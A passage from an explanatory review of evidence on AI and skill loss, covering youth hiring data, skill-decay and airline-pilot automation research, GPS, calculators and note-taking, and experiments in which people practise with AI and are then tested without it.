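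A more serious problem is that the result may not hold outside ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only about 2 in a large national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. So the evidence is fairly good for the office jobs that people worry about most, but the 19% figure is probably too high for the country as a whole.

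### France and Canada

The French results are broadly similar. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), ranks occupations by how easily generative AI could perform or assist with their tasks. Since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations ranked highest. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

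Fewer contracts also ended, so part of the fall in hiring may reflect workers staying in their jobs, which leaves firms fewer places to fill. Firms that use AI intensively do not employ significantly more or fewer people than other firms. Bergeaud and colleagues' exposure measure counts both jobs that AI can assist and jobs it can perform. It is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular skill is losing value, since AI assistance can make a skill worth more.

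CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes a Statistics Canada study of labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. The agency classified jobs by their exposure to AI and by whether AI was more likely to complement or replace the worker. Between the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure, but only from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs where AI could most easily replace people.

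Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. But it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, thinks firms may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic. Mehdi also points to US tariffs and large swings in immigration, which make any effect of AI in Canada hard to isolate.

The definition of exposure probably doesn't explain why the Canadian and American results disagree, because Statistics Canada separated out the jobs that AI could replace, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest falls. Age may explain some of the disagreement. The Canadian group starts at 15, so it includes many teenagers working in shops and restaurants, while the American study covers full-time workers just old enough to have finished a degree. The studies also measure different outcomes. A hiring rate is normally new hires as a share of people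 already employed, so it can hold steady while an occupation shrinks and takes on fewer people each year.

Other Canadian evidence is closer to the American pattern. The Bank of Canada found that since 2019, unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work relative to those in less exposed ones, while people in both groups have left or lost jobs at about the same rate. But that period includes three years before ChatGPT existed.

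### What pay says about a skill

These three national studies measure demand for jobs, and each job combines many skills. A bank that stops hiring junior analysts may have less use for people who can write a report, or it may still want that skill but no longer be willing to spend two years training people in it. The models of training in the previous section predict the second result even if a fully trained analyst is worth more than ever. Freelance data come closer to the price of a single skill, because a client who pays for a product description is buying little besides writing.

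A student also needs to know how much the skill adds to their pay. Suppose a graduate with the skill has an 80% chance of a $60,000 job that uses it, and would otherwise earn $35,000. Their expected pay is $55,000. If AI cuts that chance to 65%, their expected pay drops to $51,250. The skill then adds $16,250 a year instead of $20,000. This is a real loss, but most courses that were worth taking before would still be worth taking.

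Steady pay is not much reassurance either, since wages in the Epoch AI model rise before they crash.

Wages also don't measure the value of a skill outside paid work. Someone who learned Spanish to talk to their in-laws loses nothing when employers stop asking for it. A tenant who never earns money from writing still benefits from being able to write a firm letter to a landlord, although AI can now write that letter too.

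## Skill loss under older automation: pilots, navigation and calculators

Pay and hiring figures do not measure skill loss. Researchers have tested for it most thoroughly in airline pilots, who have worked with automation for decades. There is also some evidence on satellite navigation, calculators and keyboards, and a much older body of laboratory research on what happens to skills people stop using.

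### How fast skills fade without practice

The best-known meta-analysis of skill decay, published by Winfred Arthur and colleagues in 1998, pooled 189 results from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reviews its figures. Less than a day after training, people had lost almost nothing. After more than a year without practice, they performed roughly 1.3 standard deviations worse than at the end of training, which would put an average performer at about the 10th percentile of the newly trained. They lost more on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, than on physical ones (1.15 against 0.75 standard deviations), and more in accuracy than in speed (1.02 against 0.33).

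These averages are rough. Only three of the results came from gaps of more than a year, and the average loss after one to seven days (1.01) was larger than the loss after one to three months (0.65). This is probably because the short studies used tasks that people forget quickly, and some of the studies asked people to memorise nonsense syllables. When Tatel repeated the analysis on studies from the same period but kept only skills that involve movement, the loss of accuracy in the first week fell to 0.13.

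Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Without regular use, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months.

In Tatel's dissertation, an earlier version of the same analysis, training raised accuracy by an average of 1.49 standard deviations. Trainees lost about 0.25 of that almost at once and another 0.08 each month. After six months the loss is 0.25 + (6 × 0.08) = 0.73, or about half of the original gain.

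If the loss continued along the same straight line, the whole gain from training would be gone in about 15 months. This seems unlikely for people who have done a job for years, and the studies measure what people keep from a course of training, which is usually much shorter than a career. Nearly half of the gaps were under a week and only 14 were longer than a year, so there is little data on long gaps. Even occasional use slowed the loss of accuracy, and people kept real-world skills better than artificial laboratory ones.

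Tatel, however, suspects that the true losses are larger than the estimates, because tests usually allow several attempts and people start relearning as they take them. This could also explain why complex skills seem to last longer than simple ones. In *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (2024), Arthur, Naber and colleagues point out that a complex task takes longer to test, which gives people more time to relearn it. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who had learned a complex command-and-control simulation lost only 0.11 standard deviations after eight weeks.

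These monthly rates don't apply directly to writing or speaking, because Tatel left out tasks with a purely verbal output. They are not evidence that a person who lets AI write for six months will lose half of their ability to write.

### Relearning is quicker than learning

The first researchers in this field experimented on themselves. Tatel describes a psychologist, Swift, who practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, then retrained for 11 days and compared the two learning curves. Another, Hill, learned to type over five months and tried again after 25 years and after 50, by then aged over 80. Both had got worse, but they relearned faster than they had first learned, a difference psychologists call savings.

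In *The Doing*, a review for the research organisation MITRE, Gawron (2019) quotes a 1972 literature survey which found that people typically regained their trained level of skill in less than half the original number of practice trials.

Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, trained 38 beginners to keep a simulated airliner level using a sidestick. Each did 100 practice runs of 90 seconds, two and a half hours in all. Six months later most had got worse, but most of those returned to their trained level within 25 runs, which took less than 40 minutes. One was still considerably worse after 25 runs. The losses seemed to come early and then level off rather than continue steadily until no skill was left, since people tested after two or three months had declined about as much as those tested after six.

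In *A Study of the Effect of Time on the Instrument Skill*, Seltzer and McBrayer (1971) tested 70 private and commercial pilots who had held their licences for between six months and nine years, and found that their ability to fly on instruments also declined with time. According to Gawron, the commercial pilots needed 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air to become proficient again, while the private pilots needed 50 minutes on the ground and two and a half hours in the air.

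People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, an effect called savings, which makes deskilling less alarming in any job where they have some warning. An accountant who has forgotten how to do something by hand can usually take an afternoon to relearn it, but someone giving CPR has no time to do so, and the first few compressions may decide whether the patient lives. Savings also don't help with never-skilling, because a person who never learned the skill has nothing to relearn.

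### Pilots who stopped flying

In the classic experiment on forgetting how to fly, published in full in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer gave one group 5 training trials in instrument flying and another group 10, then tested both after four months without practice. Gawron reports that both groups forgot procedures more than they lost the ability to control the aircraft. Emergency procedures were among those forgotten most. The group with more training performed better throughout.

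Boeing researchers found much the same when they trained people to fly a simulated spacecraft into orbit. The trainees' control of the craft held up moderately well for about three months, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated badly after one month.

There is some dispute about why procedures fade faster. A 1976 review that Gawron quotes concluded that the two kinds of task do not differ fundamentally after accounting for how they are organised. Steps that follow logically from one another may be harder to forget than a checklist of unrelated switches. If so, the loss of cockpit procedures is a poor guide to what happens to reasoning, where each step usually depends on the one before.

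In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which mental skills fade first by putting 24 airline pilots through a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were current, eight had not flown that type of aircraft for 6 to 12 months, and eight had not flown it for 12 to 24 months. Gathering information, combining it and making rough estimates seemed to fade more than planning, prediction and communication. Pilots kept their knowledge of local terrain and traffic but forgot details of how the autopilot and the navigation computer work, so the ability to use automation can also decay.

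These results are only suggestive, because each group had just eight pilots. Half of the 24 pilots had difficulty programming and checking a holding pattern, and current pilots did no better than the rest, so time away from flying does not explain all of the difficulties.

### Pilots who let the automation fly

Most airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the flying. An autopilot moves the controls, a flight director shows the pilot which control movements to make, and a flight management computer follows a route that the pilots enter before departure. The crew mostly supervises, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that this removes the practice they would need to take over.

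Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours each. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours. All said they had trained thoroughly in flying by hand without a flight director and in navigating by radio beacon. Only two still practised that kind of hand flying, even occasionally, and none practised radio beacon navigation.

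The table shows how often the pilots made a significant error when the relevant automation was off. For speed, that meant being off by more than 10 knots, and for altitude, by more than 300 feet. In a missed approach, the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away.

| Kind of skill | Task | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-eye | Stay on course during arrival | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Hand-eye | Hold altitude during arrival | 5 of 48 (10%) |
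| Hand-eye | Hold speed during arrival | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Hand-eye | Stay on the descent path to the runway | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Hand-eye | Hold speed during a missed approach | 12 of 32 (38%) |
| Cognitive | Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Cognitive | Follow altitude instructions on the chart | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Cognitive | Stay above the minimum altitude on approach | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Cognitive | Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 (25%) |
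| Cognitive | Fly the correct heading after a missed approach | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Cognitive | Identify the point for a missed approach | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-eye skills were rusty but mostly intact. The arrival results support this, because the pilots also missed 4 of 48 speeds with the autopilot on, and the difference between the conditions was not statistically significant. The missed-approach results fit the conclusion less well, as hand-flying seems to hold up only until the workload rises. Pilots made 2 speed errors in 32 with the flight director and automatic throttle on, compared with 12 with everything off. (The article's text reverses these two conditions, but its table is clear.)

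When pilots missed an altitude while hand-flying the arrival, they missed it by about 730 feet on average, compared with 4,686 feet when navigating without the computer. Four pilots read aloud the chart's instruction to descend but did not descend. They had lost track of where they were and what came next, but they had not forgotten the procedure, since they could still work the beacon equipment. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the navigation test without an error.

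The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three faults. Nearly all the pilots noticed each time that something was wrong, but they were less good at identifying the problem.

- **A slow altimeter.** Eleven of the 16 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit. Twelve strayed from their altitude, and 13 eventually diagnosed the fault.
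- **A skewed heading indicator.** Ten compared it with another instrument, six flew off course, and only nine diagnosed the fault.
- **False airspeed on every display.** Fifteen of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. At the first warning 14 lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added thrust.

The airspeed test was hard because no instrument in the cockpit showed the correct speed. But pilots who said they sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others on any of the three tests, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

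This study cannot prove that automation caused the decline, because nobody had tested these pilots years earlier and there was no comparison group who navigated by beacon every day. The best clue to the cause is that pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). An experimenter asked them about every two minutes whether their mind was on the flight. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow the computer's work closely and lose them if they stop paying attention. The study had only 16 pilots, though, and it is equally possible that weaker pilots find it harder to concentrate.

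However, it is difficult to pay attention to a machine that almost never fails. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes a companion study from the same simulator sessions, in which pilots' minds sometimes wandered when little was happening. Designers had meant cockpit automation to give pilots more time to think ahead.

### The disagreement about hand-flying

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, reached a gloomier conclusion about hand-eye skills. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach to a runway by hand, without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who might land only two or three times a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, who landed 16 or 17 times. Recent practice predicted performance much better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

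Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams measured performance. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot crossed a threshold, which for the path to the runway meant the needle reaching the edge of its gauge. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured the average distance from the ideal path. These measures can give different results because a pilot can become noticeably less precise long before becoming unsafe. Suppose one pilot holds the needle a tenth of the way to the edge and another holds it halfway. Casner and colleagues would count no errors for either pilot, while Haslbeck and Hoermann would record a deviation five times larger for the second.

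The studies also made different comparisons. Casner and colleagues compared the same pilots with the automation on and off, and their sample of 16 was too small to reveal a moderate effect of recent practice. Their pilots flew the 747-400, which is mainly a long-haul aircraft, so they probably resembled the weaker group in the larger study. Both sets of results can be right if long-haul pilots are generally rusty but still fly an ordinary approach well enough.

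Haslbeck and Hoermann claim in their subtitle that automation erodes flying skills, but their comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots cannot separate the effect of automation from that of making fewer landings. A ten-hour flight includes only one landing, however much of it the pilot flies by hand. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since airlines do not assign pilots to them at random. A 1995 experiment by Veillette comes closer to isolating the effect of automation. Friedrich (2021) explains in *The influence of training level on manual flight* that the experiment compared pilots of more and less automated aircraft and found significant differences in how they controlled the aircraft by hand, especially in abnormal situations.

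Pilots can misjudge their own loss of skill. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which airline pilots believed they were still highly skilled, yet flew every manoeuvre below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. In a 1998 Australian survey, 43% of pilots said their manual flying had got worse since they moved to highly automated aircraft. If pilots can overrate a skill that examiners regularly test, office workers could easily overrate one that nobody tests, so surveys that ask people whether AI has affected their abilities deserve some suspicion.

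### Satellite navigation

The worry about GPS is that drivers who follow its directions stop forming a mental map. In a 2020 paper in Scientific Reports, Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments where they had to find their own way. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory.

This correlation could mean that people with a poor sense of direction buy GPS devices. Dahmani and Bohbot found that heavier users did not rate their own sense of direction as any worse, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation because self-ratings are not a test of ability.

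The researchers also retested 13 of the drivers three years later. The more someone had used GPS in the meantime, the more steeply their spatial memory had declined. This is better evidence than the first result because it compares each person with their own earlier score, so a lifelong poor sense of direction cannot explain it. But it is still a correlation, and it comes from only 13 people, who chose how much to use GPS. Someone whose memory was already slipping might have come to rely on it more. Only a trial that assigned drivers to use GPS or do without it for a few years could settle the question, and it would be hard to recruit people willing to go without.

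Even if GPS causes the decline, many drivers would accept it. They get lost less often than they used to, and they can usually find the way home if the phone dies. The loss would matter more if spatial memory were useful for other things, but these tests do not show that it is.

### Calculators

Hembree and Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary mathematics lessons generally got slightly better at working with pencil and paper, both on routine exercises and on problems. Teachers and parents had feared that calculators would leave children unable to do arithmetic, but sustained use seemed to harm basic skills only in fourth grade, at about age nine or ten. Calculator users of all ages had a better attitude to mathematics than non-users.

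Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies came to a similar conclusion. Pupils' skills improved when they could use calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests did not allow calculators, the results were mixed, but calculator use did not hold back the development of mathematical skills. The results from tests without calculators matter more here because they measure unaided performance.

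Calculators are the clearest case of a feared skill loss that turned out to be small, and people often cite them to reassure parents about AI. But the studies tested schools that added calculators while still teaching arithmetic, so they provide little evidence about schools that replace that teaching with calculators. The fourth-grade result suggests why this difference matters. Children of that age are still learning to multiply and divide on paper, and a machine that does it for them may take away practice they need, which older pupils have mostly had already.

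The two meta-analyses are also about never-skilling, since their subjects are children who are still learning. They do not show whether an adult who has used a calculator for thirty years can still do long division. Many probably can't, and few people consider that a problem.

### Handwriting and typing

The strength of Villasenor's keyboard analogy depends partly on what people lost when they stopped writing by hand. Studies suggest they did lose something, though how much depends on age.

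Young children seem to learn letters better by writing them than by typing them. In a 2005 experiment by Longcamp and colleagues, 76 children aged three to five practised letters for three weeks, half by hand and half on a keyboard. Among the older children, those who wrote by hand recognised the letters better afterwards, probably because forming a letter makes a child attend to its shape, while every key feels the same.

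The evidence for adults is about taking notes. Mueller and Oppenheimer reported in 2014 that students who took notes on a laptop did worse on conceptual questions about a lecture than students who wrote by hand. The laptop users copied more of the lecture word for word. In 2021, Urry and colleagues repeated the first of the 2014 experiments with 142 students. The laptop users again copied more, but they did no worse on the questions. A 2024 meta-analysis of 24 studies by Flanigan and colleagues found a small advantage for handwritten notes, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

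So the keyboard seems to have done adults little harm, which supports Villasenor's analogy. Mueller and Oppenheimer's explanation is less helpful to his case. They thought handwriting helped because it is slow. Students who cannot write down every word have to decide what matters and summarize it, and that work makes them remember the lecture. If this explanation is right, the harm comes from skipping that thinking, and someone who asks AI for a summary skips it deliberately, while a typist may only do so by accident.

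### What carries over to AI

Of the findings about pilots, the reassuring one, that well-practised hand-eye skills last, applies least to AI, because few people use a chatbot to replace such skills. The tasks they hand over are closer to those Casner's pilots did worst, such as keeping track of a situation, deciding what comes next and working out why two readings disagree. A programmer who lets AI find every bug is giving up practice at diagnosis, much as those pilots had.

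The older tools also each took over one narrow skill. Someone who relied on both a calculator and GPS still wrote letters, planned projects and argued with colleagues. AI can do part of each of these tasks, so a heavy user may lose practice at several related skills at once and do less other work that would maintain them.

Breadth could also protect people from losing skills. An airline pilot can practise beacon navigation only in an aircraft or a simulator, while people practise reasoning and explaining all day. A manager who never drafts another report will still have to explain a decision in a meeting or persuade a teenager to revise. Such general skills may be harder to lose than any single procedure, but the studies of older tools cannot show which effect is larger.

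These cases are also a poor guide to people who use the machine from the start. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings assume pilots first master flying by hand, and might not hold if airlines cut back that training. Similarly, people can relearn a skill faster than they first learned it only if they learned it to begin with. Adults who learned to write before 2022 are in roughly the same position as those pilots, but children who have had AI since primary school are not. The nearest evidence for those children is the fourth-grade result on calculators.

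Calculators were easier for schools to control than AI will be. A teacher could withhold calculators until the class had learned long division, then test pupils without them. But pupils do much of their writing at home, where the teacher cannot see whether they are using AI.

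## Experiments that give people AI and then take it away

The most informative calculator studies tested pupils without their calculators, and researchers have now run similar experiments with AI. They randomly assign people to practise a task with or without AI, then test everyone without it. In most of these experiments, the people who had practised with AI did worse. The differences are often modest, and people who asked AI for explanations seem to have done better than those who asked it for answers.

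### Why the test has to be unaided

A productivity study measures how well people perform with AI, so it cannot separate what the person learned from what the AI did. That may not matter to an employer who intends to keep paying for AI, but it matters to a school. In a review of research on AI in education, Microsoft (2025) similarly notes that industry first looked to these tools for productivity gains, while teachers have other priorities, such as developing students' critical thinking.

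Students who practise with AI can score lower than students who practise alone without having lost any skill. Suppose both groups start by knowing 30% of the material, and after an hour those who practised alone know 60% and those who practised with AI know 50%. The AI group scores 10 points lower on the test, but it still learned 20 points' worth of material when it could have learned 30. To show that people got worse, a researcher would also need a comparable score from before they used AI, and most of these experiments don't have one.

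### School mathematics in Turkey

In the largest classroom trial, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published their paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, in 2025 under the title *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades, so they had a reason to try. For the practice, each class had one of three kinds of help:

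- **Books and notes only.** This was the control group.
- **A plain chatbot.** It ran on GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT.
- **A guided tutor.** It ran on the same model, with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. It also had the correct answer and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

On the practice problems, the control group, which had only books and notes, averaged 28%. The plain chatbot raised scores by 14 percentage points, or 48%, and the guided tutor raised them by 36 points, or 127%. On the exam, the control group averaged 32%. Students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored about 5 points, or 17%, lower, and those who had practised with the guided tutor scored almost the same as the control group. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that a school looking only at the practice work might have concluded that both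 tools dramatically improved learning.

The 17% drop is 5 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. That is a small effect, but it came from using a chatbot for only part of a single lesson.

Students with the guided tutor more than doubled their practice scores and learned about as much as they would have from the textbook. The margin of error rules out a gain or loss in learning of much more than a tenth of a standard deviation. This is good evidence that a better design can prevent the harm, but no evidence that it makes students learn more.

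The plain chatbot probably did harm because students copied its answers. Their most common message asked for the answer. The chatbot's arithmetic errors also hurt their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors, although students who were reading the solutions should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily. The chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time, so it could instead have done harm by misleading students. But then they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems it reasoned about wrongly, and Bastani and colleagues found no sign of this.

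The result probably still applies to newer models, even though GPT-4 is now very old. A current model would get almost all of these problems right, which would raise practice scores further and make copying more tempting.

The students misjudged what they had learned, much as pilots overrated their manual flying. Those who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who used the guided tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Both tools narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but the gap returned to its usual size in the exam. This qualifies Villasenor's point about fairness, because AI made the students' work more equal but not their abilities.

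### Giving up on fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did three more problems without help.

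People could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows the results for the final problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever using AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
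| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first version had a flaw that probably exaggerated the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, in order to leave out people who could not do fractions at all. But someone with AI could get 3 right by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the weakest people were mostly removed from the control group but stayed in the AI group.

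In the second version, everyone did three easy problems before the AI appeared, and Liu and colleagues dropped people who got all three wrong. The two groups' exclusion rates were now about equal, at 12% and 13%. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (Cohen's d fell from 0.45 to 0.20). The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, but that difference was no longer statistically significant.

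The fairer exclusion rule may not explain all of the change. Liu and colleagues also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the test, so both groups had to adjust to losing something. And because everyone saw the solutions to the three easy problems, the AI group got a short lesson in fractions before it could start copying. Whatever the reason for the change, the second version is the better experiment, and it found a small effect. Among people who got all three easy problems right, the gap was still 7 points.

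In the reading experiment, people read pairs of short texts and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without AI and then three on their own. On those three, the AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%.

People who had been using AI seem to have made less effort once they had to read for themselves. This is a likelier explanation for the control group's lead than an improvement in its reading, since five questions can't teach an adult much about reading. The skipped problems also suggest less effort. Skips count as wrong answers, and in all three experiments the difference in skipping is about half as large as the difference in problems solved. Some of the people who skipped would have got the answer wrong anyway, but much of the gap may come from people being unwilling to try rather than unable to solve the problems.

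Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might have this effect. Once people have seen a problem solved in seconds, working on one for two minutes may feel slower and harder than it used to. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out that they could have solved it. The experiments did not test either explanation directly.

An online task with fixed pay also gives people little reason to persist. Someone whose job depended on the answer would presumably try harder. But lack of effort probably doesn't fully explain the results, because the Turkish students did worse on an exam that counted towards their grades.

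After the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used it:

- 61% had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems.
- 27% had asked for hints or clarification. They solved 76%.
- 12% said they had not used it. They solved 89%.

The people who asked for hints may have differed from the start from those who asked for answers, so the results don't show that asking for hints protects people from the harm. The people who ignored the AI did much better than the control group, which had no AI and solved only 77%. Their conditions were almost the same, so the people who ignored the AI were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less interested. All the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems, but such a short test would miss many differences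 in ability.

### Programmers learning a new tool

The fractions and reading experiments used skills that adults already had. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people could learn something new while using AI. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for writing programs that handle several jobs at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with it. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution if asked. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

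The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The effect is large (Cohen's d of 0.74), but with only 52 participants, the estimate is imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. An earlier pilot with 20 people had produced a d of 1.7, and Shen and Tamkin planned the main trial assuming an effect half that size.

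The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with AI completed both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding the ideas that the quiz covered, so fixing them was good preparation. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not vary the number of errors separately from the use of AI.

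More than half of the participants in the trial had been coding for at least seven years, and only four had been coding for three years or less. Yet Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, and The Next Web's *Never-skilling* presents the trial as evidence that juniors who use AI never learn to debug. The trial is about experienced programmers learning an unfamiliar tool, which makes it more relevant to working adults than the headline suggests, because people in most skilled jobs have to keep learning new things.

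The blog post *Opinionated Read* claims the opposite, that the least experienced programmers got much faster with AI without learning any less. The claim is based on the same four people, so it's no better supported.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping people from using AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. They then moved to another recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens. Liu and colleagues ran a similar risk because they recruited people online and asked them not to use AI on the test. They required answers as fractions partly to discourage calculators, but a chatbot can give fractions too.

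### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then let AI write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
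| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who had no AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged about 33%. If the way people used AI caused that difference, a programmer could avoid nearly all of the harm by asking for explanations, and would lose only a few minutes.

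The evidence for this is weak. The best score in the table comes from two people. Nobody told participants how to use the assistant, so the curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have done well anyway. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish cause and effect, and *Opinionated Read* notes that Shen and Tamkin give no significance tests for the six groups. Researchers have to assign the way of asking at random to find out whether it matters, as Bastani and colleagues did with the guided tutor and as later trials of other kinds of AI help have done.

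In the recordings, nine people pasted the AI's code and nine others retyped it. Those who retyped it took longer and did no better on the quiz. This fits Mueller and Oppenheimer's explanation of why handwritten notes help, since copying code is slow but takes little thought.

### Goedecke's objections

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when they hand all of it to AI, and thinks this is too obvious to need much proof. He objects to others using the trial as evidence that AI makes programmers slower and stupider.

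His first complaint is about speed. About half of the AI group retyped some or all of the AI's code, which baffles him because they could have pasted it. By his reading of the results, the remaining AI users were 25% faster. He is also puzzled that the trial used GPT-4o, a model well behind the best ones at the time. Both points are fair, and they make the trial a poor guide to how much time AI saves today.

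A better assistant would not make the result on learning any less worrying, because it would save more time partly by leaving the programmer with less to do. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own, to harm learning more than the chat assistant in their trial did. Programmers in the trial at least had to read the task and write a question.

Goedecke argues that someone who learns less from each task may still learn more overall by doing more tasks. In his example, a programmer who learns 75% as much per task with AI would learn as much overall as without it by completing a third more tasks in the same time.

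The trial allows a rough check of Goedecke's argument. The AI group's quiz score was about 75% of the other group's (50 ÷ 67), the same as in his example. But they took about 23 minutes instead of 25, so in the same time they could have completed only 9% more tasks. Their total learning would then be about 81% of the other group's (0.75 × 1.09). This calculation favors AI, because it assumes that a tenth task with the same tool teaches as much as the first. With a modern agent, a programmer might finish five times as many tasks, and would learn more overall if each one taught more than a fifth as much as a task done without AI. Nobody has measured whether it does. Goedecke suspects that there is no substitute for working through code slowly by hand, though he thinks the faster programmer may gain breadth in return.

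He also says that companies pay engineers to deliver working software, and learning is a side effect. If AI removes that side effect, engineers may need to set aside time for study, as doctors do. He suggests this could take up to 20% of their working hours. This is a sensible answer for engineers whose employers will pay for it, but in the models of training discussed earlier, it is another cost that somebody has to cover.

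### Tests weeks later

All of these experiments tested people within minutes of their practice. *Opinionated Read* asks what Shen and Tamkin would have found if they had waited a day or a week, or had given people time to study Trio as well as use it. A quick quiz may mostly measure what people remember from the last half hour. The gap could shrink as the group without AI forgets what it learned, or it could widen if people remember best what they worked out for themselves.

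A 2025 trial by Barcaui is the main exception. Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study a topic with ChatGPT or with traditional methods, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the other group 6.85, according to ScienceAlert, so in this case the disadvantage lasted at least six weeks.

The trial tested students' knowledge of artificial intelligence, and remembering facts is different from having a skill. PsyPost reports that the findings also suggest AI tools can speed up initial learning. If the ChatGPT group finished sooner and stopped, they may have remembered less because they spent less time on the material. Students who used the time saved to review it might have done just as well, so the remedy may be more review. The result still matters, since most students who finish early will stop.

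### Essay writing and brain activity

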